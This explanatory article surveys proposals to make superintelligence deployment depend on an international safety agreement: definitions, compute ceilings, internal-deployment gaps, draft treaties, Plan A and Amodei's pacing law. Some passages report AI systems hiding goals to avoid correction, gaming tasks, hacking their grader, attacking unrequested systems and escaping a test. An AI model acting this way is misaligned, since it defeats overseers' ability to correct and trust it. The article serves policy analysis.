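# International agreement on AI safety standards as a condition for deploying superintelligence

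## What would be agreed, and what it means for deployment to depend on it

One proposal is to make an international agreement on safety standards a condition for deploying superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, monitors or limits a model, with a way to tell whether the developer has met it. Supporters hold that nobody should build or deploy such a system until the main powers have agreed on those requirements. Others want national rules or company standards first, followed by an international agreement if possible, and still others see no reason to delay deployment.

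The idea has moved quickly from research papers into politics, where people use much the same words for rather different demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026).

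### What counts as superintelligence

Published definitions of superintelligence differ in how many tasks an AI must outperform humans at, and this determines which systems an agreement would cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's definition, given in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that a system outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This difference may soon matter. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading laboratories have nearly reached AI that outdoes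 the most able humans by almost any measure of intelligence. Such AI would be superintelligence under the Future of Life Institute's definition, but not yet under the draft agreement's.

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would apply to AI that either exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The second test could cover a fairly narrow system that is very good at designing pathogens.

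Comparisons with human ability have a practical weakness as legal triggers, because a developer can make them only once the model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities. Drafters therefore use earlier markers. Scher and colleagues use compute, the computing power used in training, and would stop progress before AI reaches human level in all areas, since such a system could automate AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill lists "precursor characteristics", such as a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions.

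Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had a much broader official meaning in the United States. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI, and Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, which includes spam filters.

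*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have followed the order unevenly and that California has told its own agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Spelling can help show which meaning is intended, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the White House writes "Super Intelligence". The White House has said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on using the term, and Beijing responded politely, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A diplomatic text on "super intelligence" may therefore concern AI no more advanced than today's chatbots.

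### Four acts that an agreement could govern

An agreement could set separate rules for a developer training a model, using it in-house, offering it to customers, and publishing its weights.

In training, the developer runs an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Scher and colleagues would place their main control on training. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on this scale needs a lot of expensive hardware, which inspectors can hope to find. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who holds it can do harm by running it, so inspectors would have to police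 the running of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. Staff may have it write code, run experiments, generate training data or check the work of other models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing this use, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

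External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public, usually through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights and gives up control over the model. Anyone with enough chips can then run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and no later agreement can recall the copies. A standard written for hosted services, such as a duty to keep logs and cut off abusive users, does little to control a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Policy writers often overlook this difference and treat open release as another form of external deployment.

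### Why a condition on release alone leaves a gap

If "deploy" means external deployment, the condition "do not deploy superintelligence until there are agreed standards" does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company finishes a model that the condition forbids it to sell. The company keeps the model in-house and sets thousands of copies to work on code, experiments and data for a successor. The successor is better at this work and helps to produce its own successor sooner. This process, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next ones, is called recursive self-improvement. The company can reach superintelligence this way with no agreement in place, because the condition does not apply until it offers a model to customers.

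*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because how a company uses its best system now shapes which products exist later, and how soon. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

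A release condition would still put some pressure on developers. Sales help to pay for the next training run, and a developer that cannot sell its best model has less money and a weaker case to investors. That pressure is weaker when a state or a very rich parent company funds the developer. The condition could also make faults harder to find. Customers and outside researchers find faults in public models, and companies often fix them. A rule that blocks the release of the strongest system but leaves its internal use unrestricted removes that check from the most capable model.

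Several existing or proposed rules apply at the point of release. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A company could use a model internally for six months before giving that access and still satisfy the request. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a company to file a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. Other rules, written by a new federal department, would determine what the company may do with the model in between. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does address the loss of human control over AI, which can happen during internal use. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds the law's coverage incomplete, partly because the boundary between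 exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear.

Careful wording can close part of the gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined how legal texts use the word "deploy" and found that in most cases it could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Negotiators who want to cover AI research could add a sentence saying so, but checking what a company then does internally is much harder than checking what it sells.

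### The forms an agreement can take

"International agreement" covers several instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how tightly.

| Form | What it binds |
|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it, under international law; companies only through the laws those states then pass |
| Bilateral deal | Two governments, in law or merely by their word, depending on the text |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; the governments that sign stake their reputation |
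| Technical standards adopted country by country | Companies active in each adopting country, through its laws, licences or purchasing rules |
| Accord among companies | The companies that sign, by their own promise, unless a contract or statute backs it |

Two recent agreements fall at the looser end, since neither makes any deployment depend on a common international standard. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later at the White House, six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

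Countries can also adopt these forms of agreement in sequence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their full agreement does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations later, a pattern they see in the history of arms control.

Whatever form an agreement takes, governments could use it either to halt work or to set standards. A halt lasts until governments decide to lift it, whereas standards let a developer that meets them go ahead without reopening the treaty. Scher and colleagues want a halt. Representative Ro Khanna, who called in September 2026 for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", was asking for something closer to standards.

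### Whose agreement is needed

Hardly any of the United Nations' 193 member states could build a frontier model. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time, needs thousands of chips, and nearly all such developers are in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues therefore treat those two governments as the indispensable parties and make them the first members of the council that would run the agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two powers made a pact that included no one else, they think the next closest actor would undermine it, likely within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues, who advocate a global halt, made these estimates in 2025, and the intervals may well have changed since.

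A smaller group of states matters because it supplies the hardware for advanced AI. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that goes into them, and the Netherlands and Japan build the machines that chip factories use. These states have leverage even without a frontier developer of their own, because tracking or withholding their exports can make an agreement much easier to enforce. The frontier developers, perhaps a dozen companies, also have leverage because they hold most of the technical knowledge that a workable standard would need, although their governments can bind them.

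Such an agreement therefore requires the consent only of those able to build the technology or to stop others from building it. Requiring every government's consent would give a veto to governments with no capacity to deploy anything. Scher and colleagues insist that the agreement must still cover every country, because if only cautious countries stop, the rest will carry on. They would offer the remaining states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where those incentives failed. Countries that had little say could object that the agreement was illegitimate, since they would bear the same risks and live under the same limits as those that negotiated it.

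The number of capable parties also tends to grow. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the same result takes roughly one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, and a project that only a superpower could host becomes feasible for a mid-sized state or a large company.

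### Hard and soft dependency

A plan has a hard dependency on an agreement if the plan will not go ahead without it, and a soft dependency if the planners try to get the agreement but have a stated fallback. Suppose a family is about to move into a house with doubtful wiring. The inspection is a hard dependency if they refuse to move until an inspector has passed the wiring, however long that takes. It is a soft dependency if they book an inspector for the first of June and decide that, if he doesn't turn up, they will move in anyway with the power to the worst rooms switched off. They have to settle the fallback in advance, because a family that waits until moving day to decide will probably just move in.

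Under a hard dependency, superintelligence is never deployed unless agreement is reached. Every party whose signature is required can then hold up deployment, for good reasons or bad. A soft dependency might let a developer deploy without an agreement after a fixed date, under a national standard and outside inspection, for example. This avoids the deadlock, but it gives a government or company that prefers the fallback a motive to let the talks fail. Either kind restrains only those who adopt it, so a developer that never accepted the condition can deploy while the others wait.

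The best-known proposals differ in what deployment would depend on and in the role they give an international agreement. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not require a deal between governments. Scher and colleagues would start with an international agreement to halt development. Their conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which are problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a national department and its rules are in place. The department would have to pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait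 for them.

According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their position makes restraint depend on agreement, so a developer would go ahead if talks collapsed, whereas it would have to wait if deployment depended on agreement. A developer's offer to hold back if its rivals do the same may be sincere, but it gives no protection until they accept.

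Much of the disagreement over which arrangement to prefer is about four questions. Will the governments that matter agree, given that each fears losing ground to the other? Can anyone write a safety standard for systems more capable than their testers, precise enough that two rival states would read it the same way? Can each party check that the others comply, including inside laboratories and data centres that they would rather keep closed? And can the agreement, the standard and the checks all be in place before some developer builds superintelligence?

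## The case for agreement before superintelligence is built or deployed

People who want agreement first usually argue that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence with confidence, and that learning how may take years. No country, they say, is far enough ahead of its rivals to stop for years on its own, so only an agreement among the main powers can provide the time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it, makes this case in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

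### Nobody yet knows how to align it

Nobody can predict from a model's weights how it will act in a situation unlike its training. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still prompt the leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models often found ways to score well on a task without doing it.

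Developers of superintelligence might not get a second try. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who worries most about hidden failures. A capable system with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and hide those goals until they no longer could. Engineers normally make a product safe by finding and fixing its faults, but tests might not reveal the worst fault in a superintelligence.

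This reasoning supports the claim that nobody can be confident today, but it does not prove alignment impossible. The argument for waiting does not depend on alignment being impossible or disaster being likely. Scher and colleagues work from a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say is many experts' estimate, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. These risk estimates are opinions that can't be checked against past cases, because no superintelligence has existed.

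If developers could show that their alignment methods work, most of the case for a halt would disappear. Misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power would remain, but it is easier to argue that these justify regulating the work than stopping it. If the risk were real but much smaller than 10%, the benefits lost by waiting, such as earlier medical advances, would count for more. Miotti replies that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, that would not stop a different company from rushing ahead without the solution.

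### Learning how may take years

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months would not be enough. Developers may change their basic methods more than once on the way to superintelligence. They may also have to halt, reassess and restart training runs several times, and the delays add up. Safety measures may add development time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research. He hopes developers can first build AIs about as good as human researchers and make sure they are trustworthy. A billion of them, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might then solve the problem in a few years.

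No experiment supports a particular length for a halt. Scher and colleagues want one that could last decades, and think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do it. OpenAI had a team with this goal but has since disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team working on it now. If the approach succeeded within months, a company with a six-month lead could finish the work without any foreign government's consent. Scher and colleagues doubt it will succeed that quickly. The first AIs able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. But Kokotajlo's plan also uses AIs as researchers, so he disagrees with the companies mainly about how long people need to check those AIs before trusting their work.

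*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's proposal, argues that the amount of relevant safety effort matters more than the length of a slowdown. An agreement that stopped training for ten years but funded no alignment research could leave the world little safer.

### No country's lead lasts that long

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety and still finish first. But Scher and colleagues estimated leads of six months to about two years, much shorter than the slowdown they think necessary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead, and does not expect it to slow down voluntarily.

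In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo weakens this premise by arguing that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Rivals would then need longer than the measured gap to catch up with a leader that paused, because they would have less to copy. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. An agreement would still be needed if Chinese developers could reach the frontier through their own research.

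Without an agreement, the time available for alignment research is limited to the lead that companies have over their next competitor. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes how companies that take alignment seriously might use that lead. They would pause together for as long as they were jointly ahead, do alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence, and then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before the competitor could release one. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and thinks a global pause offers better odds, but he objects to campaigners who would give up the fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

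The last step of the argument, that only an agreement can provide the time, also assumes that governments can reach an agreement and keep it. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its plan or something like it at only 5–20%. A supporter can accept those odds and still favor negotiation, because every other option may be worse. But a supporter who also makes agreement a hard dependency should expect that superintelligence will probably never be deployed under that plan. Lifland and Alexander treat agreement as a soft dependency, since both keep a fallback.

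### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the shortest of the proposals and has attracted the widest range of supporters. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, among the signatories. Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, signed too.

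The statement's brevity made this coalition possible but leaves much undecided. It would allow a prohibition to be lifted only with both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how large a majority would count as consensus, or whether researchers employed by AI companies should have a say. It also leaves open which countries' publics must approve. Americans might support going ahead while Indians or Germans opposed it, though the result would affect all of them.

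The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, so it rests on a view about consent that is separate from the argument about alignment. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, by Hardin, also lists economic displacement, lost civil liberties and the erosion of human dignity among the dangers. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could sign for those reasons.

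### A draft agreement to halt development

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a prohibition might involve. Member states would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. They would also have to stop work that materially advances towards it, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

The United States and China would form a governing council that acts by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other countries would join the agreement as members, and the council could give some of them seats. Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

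Two further rules support the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. Developers could not add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model, since dozens of models already exceed the ceiling and many have public weights that nobody can take back. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

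Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which gives

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, about two years, so a hidden cluster just within the limit could do a small training run quickly but a forbidden one only slowly.

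Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. If they kept cutting the computation needed to a third each year, then after three years the same sixteen chips could match the result of the two-year run in about four weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

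The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, meaning permitted under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would remain legal, and people could keep using existing chatbots. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

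Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop it cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. Lifting the halt on these terms would not restart the race between companies.

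### Pause, negotiate, and race only as a last resort

The AI Futures Project ranks several plans. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach one of two deals, Plan A or Plan S. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while trying to slow China down.

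Plan S is a halt, and Lifland cites the draft by Scher and colleagues as an example. Plan A is a managed slowdown. *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 scenario for Plan A, describes the United States and China making a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arriving in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

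Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A has four principles. The first is to gain time by preventing an explosion of AI-driven research. The second is to make AI research almost completely public, including how companies train their models and what values they put into them, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it took effect, because otherwise a new race would start with ten or a hundred times the computing power of the old one.

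Under Plan A, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when it could do almost any job as well as a top human expert. Development would then pause until researchers had solved alignment. The economy would still roughly double each year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. He compares going ahead to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

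The choice between Plan A and a halt depends partly on how long the deal would last. Under Plan A, researchers could study stronger models and get useful work from them, so they would have learned more if the deal broke down after three years. But governments would have to judge repeatedly which next step was safe, and one bad judgement could be fatal. A halt needs a much simpler rule and gives officials fewer chances to make that mistake.

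### The campaigns for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and build an international treaty against it. Member states would respond to projects outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti argues that such a treaty suits every government, because none has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. He thinks the opportunity could disappear within years, as better algorithms and smaller chips make development harder to monitor. In a September 2026 essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

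The argument from shared interest depends on what governments believe. A government that thinks nobody can control superintelligence has strong reason to want a ban. One that thinks its own scientists could control it may see a decisive military advantage in building it first. So even if Miotti is right that alignment is unsolved, his case for a treaty depends on persuading leaders of this.

ControlAI asks legislators in several countries to support a prohibition, and Miotti says more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, proposes that Britain prohibit development at home and then form a coalition of states. This would put national law before the treaty, much as Kokotajlo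 now recommends for the United States.

A newer campaign, Team Human, works through YouTube creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Its petition calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's *#TeamHuman* proposes tracking AI chips and having the United States, China and other major nations enforce common safety standards, with a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But one creator signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. The signatures are good evidence of public unease but weaker evidence of support for any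 particular treaty.

### Permanent bans and conditional delays

Some of these people want superintelligence never to exist, while others want it later and under better conditions. Senator Sanders's bill would ban it permanently and pause other advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Miotti's treaty essay also gives no condition for lifting the prohibition. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a reason that goes beyond alignment. He thinks AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligence exists, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it.

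Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project want a conditional delay, although neither promises an end date. Some supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence also want a conditional delay, while others want a lasting ban. The statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, but a signatory writing in Asia Times calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that an open letter sought in 2023. Alexander hopes for a pause of decades, during which people could either prepare for superintelligence or strengthen the pause so that it can last indefinitely.

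Supporters of a conditional delay and supporters of a permanent ban could sign the same first treaty, because they want much the same thing for the next several years. They would disagree once researchers had good evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. A conditional delay gives developers a standard to work towards and a reason to pay for safety research. Under a permanent ban nobody would need such a standard, because no result could justify deployment.

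### Would a ban concentrate power?

Any ban needs people to inspect data centres, approve training runs and punish violations. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would hold most of that power. They would have inspectors in the important facilities and could deny chips to countries outside the agreement. Because the agreement's council acts by consensus, either government could also block a third country from joining it.

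Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their control of centralised chips and their monitoring of researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They suggest limiting government abuse through shared control, narrow legal authority and openness. The comparison with private control is a good answer if companies are likely to build superintelligence soon and manage to control it. It is a weaker answer to a country that objects to being governed by two rivals, since that country would have little say either way.

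Plan A spreads power more widely. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what other countries were doing, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal would create a global central planner. Public research would let outsiders see whether a company was training its AIs to serve the company's owners. The drawback is that if the deal broke down, many more companies would be near the frontier and able to join a new race.

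### Would anyone ever lift it?

A halt could outlast the danger. Under the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government could block a proposal to relax the limits for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because its own companies had fallen behind. The condition of scientific consensus could also prolong the halt, since a determined minority of researchers could dispute for decades that it had been met. Kokotajlo openly accepts that the pause in Plan A could continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

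Supporters answer that leaders can shorten a halt that proves too long, but nobody can undo extinction. This is a strong reason to prefer delay when the risk is large, although delay also causes permanent harm. If superintelligence would have cured a disease, for example, people would die of it during an unnecessary extra decade of waiting.

A halt might also be harder to sustain for generations than to end. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They do not know whether anyone could monitor those machines, and think it would be wrong to try. A lasting halt would therefore depend on the research restrictions working almost perfectly. Negotiators could instead make the halt expire after a fixed period unless both powers renewed it, but either power could then restart the race by refusing to renew.

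## The case for national rules and company standards first

Some people who take the dangers of superintelligence seriously want governments to regulate their own companies now, and companies to adopt common standards, while diplomats pursue an international agreement that may never come. They think an agreement would strengthen these measures, but they would not forbid deployment solely because there isn't one.

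The two best-known versions of this view come from rival companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants national laws that would let a government block a dangerous model. OpenAI has proposed a common set of technical standards for many countries, which each government could adopt or ignore.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his plan on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. The first was AI's growing ability to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that judged their performance. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm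 could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had little to study. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave developers even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment research, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

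The first step is for every frontier developer to let outside safety reviewers work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He considers this the key step for verifying any company's promise to slow down, because rivals have little reason to believe such a promise unless an outsider can check it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with evaluators.

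In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the industry must first decide what "paced" development means. A limit could apply to models' capabilities, computing power, or how a company divides its resources between serving customers and building new systems.

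The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, while continuing to restrict exports of AI chips. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order. If talks with China failed, the evaluators and the rules among democracies would stay in place.

Competition with China still limits how much Amodei's plan can slow AI development. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slow by more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese systems were safe, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily,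 for instance with AI-driven drones.

### Why he rejects a full stop

In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

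Amodei's first reason is strong against a halt by democracies alone but weaker against the global halt that Scher and colleagues propose, since Chinese developers would have to stop too. He can reject that proposal on these grounds only if he also doubts that China would accept such a deal and keep it.

The second reason is that delay could postpone medical cures. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This counts against any slowdown, including Amodei's own, but much more heavily against a halt that might last decades.

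The third reason is the most disputed. Amodei thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too weak for future ones. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to hide its faults until nobody can correct them, and anyone who shares that expectation will doubt that careful development is enough.

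Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals' safety practices by continuing to develop AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. A company that stopped developing AI would presumably lose much of this influence. But Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

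### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The first principle, risk assessment, would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Both principles cover internal use, which a rule on release alone would miss.

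The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would pace development through capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which extra requirements apply. The law would block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability that might help set these thresholds.

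Amodei wants federal law to set minimum safety requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. Under such a law, companies would have to meet national safety requirements before deployment, but no foreign government could hold it up.

### The waiting period

The speed limit is the newest of the five principles. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors, which then build their own successors, with no human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would also forbid routine work that companies have done for years, such as having a model write code to filter data.

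He instead proposes requiring companies to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work.

Any such rule needs a way to establish when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a procedure for a somewhat stricter rule, which would forbid all internal use except safety testing until the period ends. The period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. If anyone changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. The developer can keep training the model in the meantime, but each later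 version it wants to use needs its own hash and waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

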